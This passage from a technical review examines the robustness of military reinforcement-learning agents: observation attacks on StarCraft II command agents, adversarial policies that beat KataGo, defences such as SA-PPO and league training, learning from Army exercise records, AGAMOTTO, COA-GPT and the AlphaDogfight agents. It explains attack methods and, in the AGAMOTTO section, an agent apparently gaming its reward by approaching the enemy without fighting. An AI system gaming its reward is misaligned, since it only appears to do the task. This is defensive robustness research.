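The exception was the A3C agent in TigerClaw, which lost much less reward than the others even when ε was above 0.1. It had also earned much less than the PPO agent before the attack. To test whether the algorithm explained this resistance, the researchers stopped training a PPO agent after a million steps, when it performed about as badly as the A3C agent, and it resisted the attack in a similar way. Both agents gave nearly the same orders with or without the false readings. An agent that hardly responds to its observations is difficult to fool but commands badly, so the ratio of reward under attack to ordinary reward, which Dabholkar and colleagues used to compare the algorithms,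 can make a poor agent look robust. On that ratio, A3C was slightly better than PPO at low noise and worse at high noise, and the researchers did not conclude which was more robust.

Dabholkar and colleagues tested no defence, but they recommend adversarial training and detection of altered inputs as future work. They also measured rewards only under deliberate attack, so their results don't show how the agent would cope with ordinary sensor errors.

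This test is severe because the attacker has a full copy of the network. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) instead addresses attackers who have no access to the agents' internal workings. In one StarCraft battle, the attacks it compares reduced a team's win rate from 100% to between 0% and 32%.

### Why one wrong reading can spoil a battle

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined this kind of attack formally as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the usual RL setting, written with a reward R, a probability p of moving from one state to another and a discount γ on later rewards. Zhang and colleagues add an adversary ν, which replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s).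 The value of a policy π under attack is then

$$\tilde V(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

The false state appears only in the policy term. The agent chooses its action a from the false state it observes, but the next state s′ and the reward depend on the true state. This differs from RARL, where the adversary's push changes the aircraft's true state by moving it.

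The last term of the formula, γṼ(s′), contains all the later rewards, so one bad action can affect everything that follows. Suppose Blue's five groups, fighting together, would destroy ten Red units and lose one, for 90 points. A single false reading sends the aviation to an empty sector. The other groups meet Red without air support, destroy three units and lose five, for −20 points. The lost units don't come back even if every later reading is accurate, and the agent has to command the remaining force in a position it may rarely have met in training.

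Long battles give an attacker many chances. If each of 50 decisions has an independent 2% chance of going wrong, about 64% of battles will include at least one error. An attacker can also wait for the decision that matters most. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) describes a way to rank observations and moments by how much harm altering them does, and tries it on a strategic game called CyberStrike. Such a ranking could help testers decide what to protect.

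Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss from the worst adversary is at most αD. Here D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false reading can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and

$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

where R_max is the size of the largest single reward. With γ = 0.9, α is 182 times R_max, and with γ = 0.99 it is 19,802 times. The bound grows quickly when distant rewards matter, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, two total returns can never differ by more than 200 times R_max, so the bound provides new information only when D is below about 1%.

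Finding a good policy is also harder under these attacks than in ordinary RL. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing, because the adversary always makes it mistake one state for another. A policy that acts at random earns something, since false readings do not affect it. They also prove that no single policy may be best in every state.

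### Training against false observations

The bound suggests defending the policy by penalising it during training when a small change to its observation would change its action. The badly trained StarCraft agents already kept their actions steady under such changes, but they were not competent. Zhang and colleagues' method, SA-PPO, is meant to produce the same steadiness in an agent that still earns a high reward. They compared SA-PPO with ordinary PPO and with a simple form of adversarial training that attacked the agent's observations in half of the training steps.

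| Simulated robot | Training | Reward without attack | Reward under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 733 |
| One-legged hopper | Simple adversarial training | 174 | 42 |
| One-legged hopper | SA-PPO | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary PPO | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Simple adversarial training | 234 | 98 |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO | 6,624 | 6,074 |

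Simple adversarial training made both robots perform worse, both with and without an attack, probably because an agent given false readings from the start has trouble learning the task at all. SA-PPO worked very well on the humanoid, but the hopper still lost about 60% of its reward under attack.

Adversarial training doesn't always fail this badly. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) shows one episode in which four agents must reach their goals under an FGSM attack. Only one arrived with ordinary PPO, while all four did with adversarially trained PPO. Dabholkar and colleagues used the same type of attack, so the result is encouraging for their agent, although path finding is simpler than commanding a battle. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes another option, which is to train the agent and an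 observation adversary in turn, much as RARL does.

### Beating superhuman Go programs with legal moves

An enemy can also attack without tampering with the agent's sensors, by behaving in ways the agent has never encountered. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to do this to one particular victim. The StarCraft agent would be an obvious target because it had fought only a scripted Red force, but the most thorough experiments with adversarial policies come from the board game Go.

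In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through self-play and is far better than any human. The adversaries could query its network during training but could not see its parameters, and they made only legal moves.

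The first adversary induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search (looking ahead). The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when this could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But a new adversary trained against the patched program learned a different attack, called "cyclic", which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

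The cyclic adversary loses to most amateur Go players. Yet one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. This suggests that an enemy could use a computer to find a weakness in a military system and then teach people to exploit it.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began a mild form of adversarial training, in which 0.08% of self-play games started from cyclic positions. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the defended program, and the adversary began to win again with a slightly different version of the attack.

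Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two other defences and later versions of this one. In one of the new defences, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the attacker's win rate and the number of positions the victim examined before each move, because examining more positions usually makes the victim harder to beat.

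| Victim | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
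| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | New, not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, further positions added | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
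| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defender almost always beat the attackers it had already met, and the newly trained attacker rarely won when the defender searched 4,096 positions. But that attacker won 81% of games at the lower search setting, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. The program had learned to defend against particular examples of the cyclic attack without learning the general idea, since to a human player the new versions differ only slightly from the old one and are no harder to stop.

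Over the nine rounds, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate many different attacks with less computing, since defending against any one known attack requires little. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

### What self-play leaves out

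Self-play resembles adversarial training in that the agent always faces an opponent of its own strength that is playing to win. Idealised versions provably reach a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can exploit the agent, but KataGo is strong evidence that this guarantee doesn't carry over to practice. KataGo trained against a copy of itself, which also misjudged ring-shaped groups, so training gave the copy no incentive to build the positions that would expose the error. A weak player with a different style could reach those positions easily.

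Self-play is the likely cause, but the experiments don't prove it. The vision transformer result rules out KataGo's original network design as the sole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the problem lies in deep learning more generally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but there is good reason to expect military agents to be more vulnerable. Go has fixed rules and few legal moves, and KataGo plays it far better than people do. A military simulation allows many more actions, and its agents are usually much less capable. A high win rate in self-play should therefore not count as evidence that an agent is robust, and this includes the air-combat agents that train this way.

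Supporters of self-play can reply that the remedy is to train against more varied opponents. In league training, an agent faces a pool of its past versions and specialist agents that look for its weaknesses. Both Go teams consider such methods promising. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a racing agent faced its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise one of 20 fixed opponents that behaved differently from one another.

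Measurements of how much this helps are mixed. *Learning to Contest* (2026) covers a task in which agents share a resource and a selfish agent tries to take more than its share. An unprotected group scores 6, and lower is better. Groups trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, while those trained against one fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24. In a two-player test in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, a newly trained opponent succeeded 94% of the time against league-trained agents. Against agents trained with independent PPO, it succeeded 96% of the time on one side of the game and 91% on the other, so the league made no clear difference. Training against varied opponents can reduce the weakness, as Czempin and Gleave also found, but how much depends on whether the pool contains the kind of opponent the agent will meet.

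### Newer defences for teams of combat agents

Recent work on StarCraft focuses on teams in which each unit has its own agent, and these teams can fail when an attacker disrupts their cooperation. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that first forces one agent into a harmful action and then does the same to the teammates that respond most strongly, such as those that come to its aid. A planning model predicts when the attack will do the most damage. Their defence, WALL, trains the team under this attack so that the team doesn't depend on a few helpers. They report that earlier defences were highly vulnerable to the attack and that WALL was significantly more robust.

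The same research group developed a defence called IBAL, described in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026). In training, it repeatedly splits the team in two, hides from one part the observations that reveal most about the other, and alters actions so that the two parts stop coordinating. In one eight-unit example, a single unit could no longer observe its seven teammates. The researchers report better results than earlier methods under various attacks and when some agents were missing. The result with missing agents is more persuasive, because it tests a different problem from the attack IBAL trained on, which any defence should handle well.

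As in Go, a newly trained attacker is a harder test. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party Open Systems* (2025) reports such a test of PATROL, an existing defence, in StarCraft II. PATROL worked when one attacker faced one defender with prior knowledge of the attack, but it failed against retrained attackers.

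## Learning from United States Army exercise records

The opponents in the StarCraft II experiments were all programs. One of the maps copied the terrain around the National Training Center (NTC) at Fort Irwin, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force of real soldiers. These exercises, called rotations, last about two weeks, and instruments record who moved, who fired and who was hit. The records offer a model examples of decisions people made against other people, which scripts cannot provide.

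### The training-center database

In May 2026 the Army Research Laboratory announced a secure, searchable database of records from the Army's Combat Training Centers, which include the National Training Center (NTC). The database works offline and is separate from the live system that runs the exercises. According to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers unlock the power of performance data to enhance Soldier lethality* (2026), it combines sensor readings with trainers' written assessments and reports. For example, the sensor readings might show that a tank company halted below a ridge for forty minutes, and the trainer might write that its commander was waiting for artillery support.

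The laboratory wants to use the database to find trends across similar brigades, expose gaps in training and doctrine, predict logistical needs and compare units that are trying new equipment. It presents AI research as an expansion of this work. The announcement does not report any model trained on the records, so it also reports none hardened against adversarial attacks. Army officials still expect such data to matter for AI. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Heininger (2025) quotes the colonel in charge of data and AI projects as saying that the Army can offer companies data and access to soldiers.

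*Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition* (Cady, 2018) describes an earlier Army archive that also combined several years of instrument data with after-action reviews. The claim that researchers and leaders can now exploit these data "for the first time" is therefore too strong. Funding for that archive ended in the mid-1990s. *Data Analytics Development from Military Operational Data* (Downey, Ellis et al., 2021) still described the NTC's records as largely unexplored. That study used five of the 30 rotations available to its researchers.

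Cady also explains how the NTC collected its data at the time of his research. Each vehicle reported its position after moving 25 metres or after ten minutes, whichever came first. When a crew fired, the weapon sent a record to the central database and emitted a coded laser beam. Sensors on the target detected the beam, and the system worked out the result, from a near miss to complete destruction.

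The record had large gaps. The system could track 3,300 vehicles and soldiers at once, which Cady says is less than half of the vehicles active in an exercise. It did not record where missed shots landed. Analysts could match only about 60% to 80% of hits to the shots that caused them, up from about 30% in earlier decades.

### Imitation learning

Imitation learning, the most direct use of such records, proceeds in three steps:

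1. Convert the records into pairs, each consisting of a situation and the action a unit took in it.
2. Train a network to predict the action from the situation, just as a classifier learns to predict a label from an image.
3. Let the network act on its own predictions, first in a simulator.

A network trained to copy decisions from exercise records fails mainly because small errors build up, as they also do for policies moved out of a simulator. One wrong decision can take the unit somewhere no recorded unit went, where the network has no example to copy.

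The network also copies bad decisions. Cady points out that units at the NTC have to take risks and make mistakes to learn. The trainers' assessments may therefore be the most valuable part of the new database, because a developer could use them to exclude poor decisions or give them less weight.

The instruments record more than the commander knew. Suppose a company drove into a valley because nobody had reported the enemy behind the next hill. A network trained on the true positions of both sides may learn that competent commanders ignore an enemy behind a hill. The input should contain only what the commander could see or had heard at the time, and reconstructing that requires radio logs or a trainer's notes.

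### Offline reinforcement learning and the rarely tried route

Offline RL tries to do better than the recorded decisions. The developer adds a reward to each recorded step, such as points for ground gained and a penalty for losses. The algorithm then estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, by repeatedly moving each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

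where r is the recorded reward and, as before, s′ is the next state and γ the discount. Finally, the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate in each state. It can combine a good opening from one rotation with a good finish from another, even if no unit ever did both.

Its main failure is overconfidence about actions that rarely appear in the records. Suppose units could reach an objective by two routes. The figures are invented.

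| Route | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 95 | 63% | 53% to 72% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An algorithm that compares only success rates chooses B, but five attempts are far too few to justify that choice. If B's true success rate were 60%, slightly below A's observed rate, five attempts would produce four or more successes about one time in three. Two more failures would reduce B's record to 4 of 7, or 57%.

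The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose units had tried ten minor routes five times each, and each route really worked half the time. The chance that at least one of them shows a success rate of 80% or more is about 87%, so an algorithm that looks for the highest estimate will usually find a route that was just lucky. In ordinary RL, the agent would try the route again, fail and lower its estimate, but an offline algorithm cannot try anything, so the error stays. The max in the update also passes the error backwards, so every earlier decision that leads towards the lucky route is overestimated too.

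Offline methods therefore penalise actions with little support in the records. A simple way is to rank the routes by the lower end of their intervals, which puts route A first, with 53% against 38%. Methods for neural networks usually do something similar, either by lowering the estimated value of unusual actions or by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

The drawback of this caution is that the model will tend to recommend what the Army already does. If B really is better, it will take more trials to show it. With 20 successes in 25 attempts, B's interval would start at 61% and the ranking would change. That is a reason to give a promising but rare option more trials in a simulator or at the next exercise.

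The interval is also valid only if the attempts were comparable. Perhaps only the best units chose B, or units chose it only after scouts had found it undefended. More records of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing this bias. The developer would need to know why each unit chose its route, which a trainer might also have written down.

### Fitting a simulator to the records

Correcting a simulator with the records, before any policy trains in it, takes four steps:

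1. Choose simulator settings that the records can measure, such as how often a tank hits its target at a given distance.
2. Estimate those settings from the records.
3. Replace the simulator's original values and run it again.
4. Compare the results with recorded battles that played no part in the fitting.

Cady carried out the first three steps with NTC data. He wanted to improve the simulations that the Army uses to decide which vehicles to buy, and he did not train a model. He used the records to estimate the probability of a hit, the rate of fire, the spacing of vehicles in a unit and the unit's speed in combat. He then put these values into JCATS, a widely used military simulator. He used only the tank figures for hit probabilities because the data on infantry fighting vehicles looked irregular.

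He ran five versions of a battle, each 30 times with the original settings and 30 times with the NTC-based ones. Blue is the American side.

| Average per battle | Original settings | NTC-based settings |
|---|---|---|
| Red systems destroyed | 82.6 | 71.5 |
| Blue systems destroyed | 11.6 | 19.3 |
| Red losses for each Blue loss | 7.1 | 3.7 |

The new settings roughly halved Blue's advantage. The effect was larger in the two versions with extra enemy companies, where Blue's average losses rose from 14.1 to 29.1. A policy trained with the original settings might therefore learn to attack in situations where Blue would do much worse against the NTC's opposing force.

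These results show that the choice of data matters a great deal, but they don't show that the new settings predict battles more accurately. Cady assumes that behaviour at the NTC is closer to combat, and his JCATS comparison doesn't use a real battle as a reference. The size of the effect also applies only to his scenarios and this simulator.

Calibration fails mainly because wrong settings can reproduce the right result. Suppose a company scored 12 hits in a recorded battle. A simulator can match this with 60 shots at a 20% chance of a hit or with 40 shots at 30%. If the company has only 30 rounds in the next battle, the first version predicts 6 hits and the second predicts 9. Cady reduced this problem by estimating the hit probability and the rate of fire separately. But a simulator fitted to exercise records also reproduces whatever is artificial about the exercise.

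### Biases in exercise records

Engineers understand the bias from simulated fire best, and Cady lists several ways a laser differs from a shell. The beam arrives instantly, so a gunner does not need to aim ahead of a moving target. The way the beam spreads also makes it hard to score a hit at close range. Dust, smoke, rain, camouflage nets and undergrowth can all block it. A model trained on these records might learn that a bush stops a tank shell, and then hide vehicles where a real shell would destroy them.

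Crews also often keep firing at targets they have already destroyed, because the signal for a kill is a small rotating light that is easy to miss in bright desert sun. Anyone who uses the records to predict ammunition needs, which would fit the laboratory's interest in logistics, should correct for the extra firing.

Safety rules keep some behaviour out of the records. Drivers avoid dangerous slopes, and aircraft and artillery stay in approved areas. But soldiers who know that the enemy is firing lasers may take risks they would avoid in war. A model trained on these records could therefore learn to be too cautious about terrain and too bold under fire. Offline RL makes the excess caution worse because it penalises manoeuvres that the rules kept out of the data.

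Terrain causes a similar problem. Visiting units spend a short time in this part of the Mojave Desert, while the opposing force fights there repeatedly and owes some of its success to knowing the ground. An analyst who attributes all of that success to Red's weapons or tactics will overestimate how well Red would fight elsewhere. Red's familiarity with the terrain may have affected Cady's figures too. A model could also learn to associate a particular valley with ambushes, much as the image classifiers relied on backgrounds. Cady recommends extending his methods to other training centers, which would help with both problems.

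The opposing force, which Cady describes as extremely skilled and cunning, fights with the equipment and doctrine the Army has assigned to it. A model trained only on this style of enemy could fail against another, as KataGo did. Other participants can be more predictable. According to Army research slides published by NTSA, a training and simulation association, current exercises depend on "static, scripted human terrain", meaning the civilian population.

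Some records may be missing for institutional reasons. Downey and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which the NTC's operations staff wrote that the center withheld significant portions of its data. Brigades pay for their rotations, and the center could not publish details that might embarrass their leaders. If failures are more likely to be missing than successes, the counts in the route example are wrong. Three withheld failures would make B's true record of 4 successes in 8 look like 4 in 5.

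Cady warns against using the data to judge individual units, because units would then take fewer risks and trainers would give less candid feedback. Both changes would make later records less useful for training a model. The warning is relevant to the new database because the laboratory intends to compare trends and outcomes for units with new equipment.

### AGAMOTTO: planning for a squad within six hours

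*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that should eventually recommend plans to leaders of small units. A leader enters the mission, the terrain and the expected enemy position in the Tactical Assault Kit, a widely used mapping and planning system. AGAMOTTO recreates the situation in a simulator called RIDE, where it can play out the leader's own plan or train an agent to find a better one. Corbett assumes that a leader can wait at most six hours for the answer.

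The proposed system would combine imitation learning with RL, but Corbett has so far tested only RL. A squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the NTC. The agent received only its own coordinates and those of its objective. It trained on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, with the simulation running at 50 times normal speed.

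Corbett used an RL algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour varied while it learns. The standard version also had a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Each of the other four versions differed from the standard one in a single way.

| Version | Training time (minutes) | Average reward | Enemy killed per run | Friendly losses per run |
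|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 228.9 | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 155.2 | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 209.1 | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 211.6 | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad rewards | 211.0 | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five versions finished within six hours, and none achieved the mission. Corbett thinks the agents settled too early on a policy that was only locally optimal. The reward table suggests, more specifically, that they may have learned to approach the enemy slowly and avoid the fight. An agent earned 0.002 points for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy, and a run could last 5,000 steps. If every step counts as a decision, an agent that always moved closer could collect 10 points without fighting. Destroying a ten-soldier squad earned 9.5 points (5 for the squad and 0.45 for each soldier) and ended the run. The three versions with the highest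 rewards killed nobody and lost nobody, which is consistent with this explanation.

If this explanation is right, part of the remedy is a better reward. Corbett proposes starting from a demonstration, which would be the leader's own initial plan. The demonstration would not come from exercise records, although the simulated village is part of the NTC's training area. The paper discusses two methods.

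In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network learns to tell the demonstration from the agent's behaviour, and the agent earns a reward for behaviour that this network mistakes for the demonstration. Despite the name, GAIL does not train the agent against an enemy or a disturbance, so it is not a form of adversarial training in the sense of hardening. It also ignores the mission's own rewards. Corbett therefore prefers advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), which chooses the policy π that maximises

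$$\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The average runs over the stored examples. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is expected to turn out than the policy's usual behaviour in state s, and a smaller λ makes the method more selective. An action with an advantage of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0 when λ = 1, but only about 1.6 times as much when λ = 4. The agent therefore copies the better parts of the plan more strongly and can then improve on them.

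Corbett presents the saving in training time as a hypothesis. The study reports no measured training time or score for the combined method and no comparison with human planners. Training time was not the obstacle in the reported runs, so a successful test would have to show that the agent wins. A single plan also gives the system very little to learn from, and because nobody has carried it out, the system must first run it in the simulator to find its reward.

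AGAMOTTO also optimises against the enemy the leader expects. A plan that works against a squad in one house may fail if the squad is next door. Corbett intends the finished system to simulate a range of enemy actions, which would help, but the reported training did not include a learning opponent.

### COA-GPT and its trial at Fort Irwin

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) uses a large language model to write battle plans instead of training a new agent for each battle. "COA" stands for course of action, the Army's term for one possible plan. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo short excerpts from military doctrine, the mission, a description of the terrain and the position of every unit on both sides. The model returned a plan with one order for each friendly unit, and a person could then ask for changes in ordinary language. The researchers did not train the model on exercise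 records.

The researchers tested COA-GPT in TigerClaw, the StarCraft II river-crossing battle that Dabholkar and colleagues also used. They generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than the earlier RL agents. The version that also received a map image did about as well as those agents before feedback and scored higher than they did after it. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert.

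The human feedback consisted of two fixed messages, and the first was to send both aviation units against Red's aviation. This was good advice, because Dabholkar and colleagues found that Blue's aviation was essential to winning this battle. Some of the improvement therefore came from what a person already knew about TigerClaw. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because it gave orders only at the start, while the human and the RL agents could react throughout the battle.

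COA-GPT's clearest advantage is speed. It produced a plan within seconds, while the best earlier RL agent first had to train on 112,000 simulated battles. This comparison leaves out the enormous amount of computing used to train GPT-4, but that matters little to a commander who moves to a new map, because COA-GPT needs no retraining there.

The experiment provides little evidence about robustness. Red moved to fixed defensive positions and flew a fixed patrol, and COA-GPT received Red's starting positions without errors. Goecks and Waytowich did not test false or missing reports, although an enemy would have good reason to cause them. They list a more realistic opponent as future work.

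In July 2026 the laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the software could cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. The article also describes a new interface that lets leaders show their intent by drawing on a shared map. The team's experiments with soldiers are meant to identify problems in how planners and AI work together, and the soldiers' feedback will guide the next version.

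That makes the trial a study of how people use the software. The announcement gives no planning times, plan-quality scores or comparison with a staff working without COA-GPT. It does not mention adversarial training or any use of the training-center database, although the same laboratory built both systems. The Army published the announcement on July 24, five days before the event ended, so measurements may still follow.

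The event as a whole can't fill this gap, because a good result for the division involved would not show what COA-GPT contributed. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reports about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, with a new command-and-control network as the central focus. The opposition was at least more demanding than a fixed StarCraft patrol. According to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, the simulation team worked with the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment on the ground and added computer-generated forces on both sides. But the laboratory's announcement does not report that any unit carried out a COA-GPT plan against this opposition.

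## Air-combat agents from simulation to the X-62A test jet

An agent that flies an aircraft is easier to test in the real world than one that proposes battle plans, because engineers can load the trained policy into a jet and compare the flight with the simulation. The US military has done this since December 2022 with the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA. The work grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in 2019 and 2020.

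### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA wanted to find out whether AI agents could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and practice opponents for the eight competing teams. The simplest opponent flew straight and level. A scripted one chose its manoeuvre according to the state of the fight. For instance, it could slow sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, to make the enemy overshoot.

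APL trained its most advanced opponent through self-play against a pool of its earlier versions. The newest version fought the more skilful versions more often, and joined the pool once it won often enough. This gave it varied opponents of similar skill, but self-play was not enough to protect KataGo.

Both aircraft in a fight used the same detailed F-16 flight model. An aircraft lost health while it was inside a narrow cone ahead of its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, rather than when simulated bullets hit it. It lost health four times as fast at 1,000 feet as at 2,500. A fight ended when one aircraft had no health left or dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet. If neither happened within five minutes, the fight was a draw.

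### How Lockheed Martin's team trained its agent

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent that finished second. It consisted of three flying policies and a selector that chose among them ten times a second. The chosen policy set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. The team trained all four networks with soft actor-critic, the RL algorithm that AGAMOTTO also used.

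The flying policies differed mainly in their rewards. One policy learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. The main part of its reward was

$$r = 1-\theta-(2-\theta)\,S(\phi)$$

where θ is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and φ is the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent. Both are scaled so that 0 means 0° and 1 means 180°. S is a smooth switch that rises from about 0 to about 1 as φ passes ½. Behind the opponent, S is close to 0 and the reward is about 1 − θ, which is highest when the agent points straight at its target. In front of the opponent's nose, S is close to 1 and the reward is about −1 wherever the agent points.

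The other two policies specialised in shooting. Their rewards penalised pointing away from the opponent but had no term for being behind it, so they learned to attack from every side, including head on. One went for close, damaging shots, and the other tried to keep scoring at any range. Pope and colleagues started most of the training fights with one aircraft in the other's firing cone and gave both aircraft ten times the normal health, so each fight produced far more examples of shooting and being shot at.

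The training was adversarial in its choice of opponents. The selector agent began with easy scripted opponents. Once it won more often than it lost, the team added earlier versions of the agent, its individual flying policies and imitations of other teams' agents, for a total of thirty opponents besides self-play. After the agent had fought each opponent 100 times, it faced the hardest ones more often. Each opponent had to make up at least 0.2% of the fights, which kept the agent from forgetting old opponents, and at most 11.7%, which kept it from specialising in one.

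The team tested each version in 100 fights against each of three opponents. These are the results for the version it entered in the final.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the full agent | 64 | 15 | 21 |
| Cautious shooting policy alone | 62 | 26 | 12 |
| Aggressive shooting policy alone | 65 | 16 | 19 |

The finished agent still lost about a quarter of its fights against one of its own components. Its margin of wins over losses was 134, up from 52 for the first version, so the training clearly helped. But the team chose this version because it had the best margin in these same tests, so some of its lead over the other versions may be luck, including its lead over a version with one day less training, which had a margin of 116. The test opponents also came from the team's own project, so the tests were a weak check on how the agent would handle an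 unfamiliar fighting style.

The agent lost the August 2020 final to one from Heron Systems, a small defence contractor. Pope and colleagues report that their agent beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, and Johns Hopkins APL reports the same score for Heron's agent against an experienced F-16 pilot. Five straight wins are impressive, but a pilot who could win 45% of such fights would still lose five in a row about one time in twenty.

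### What the simulated agents had that a pilot lacks

The simulator gave each agent the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health, without sensor noise. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event cautioned that such perfect information about both aircraft never occurs in a real theatre (Aviation Today, 2020). The human pilot's virtual-reality display was meant to show the same information, which made the comparison fairer, but neither side had to find the opponent or work out what it was doing from uncertain measurements.

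DARPA's program manager was also wary of the result. The Next Web (2020) quoted him as saying "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and reported the concern that the agent had exploited a quirk of the simulator.

Pope and colleagues found that a policy can be fragile even without a change of simulator. The same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different types of graphics processor. At 50 decisions a second, these differences accumulated and turned some wins into losses and vice versa. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and dealt with the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. If differences this small could change the result of a fight, a real aircraft's sensor noise and control delays could easily do so too. The team had trained against neither, and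 listed domain randomisation and imperfect information as future work.

### The agents fly a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program moved dogfighting agents from simulation to the X-62A, skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organisations flew different agents in December 2022, against simulated adversaries and with simulated weapons. The program manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, acknowledged "some differences compared to simulation-based results" and said they were to be expected. He did not say what the differences were or how large they were.

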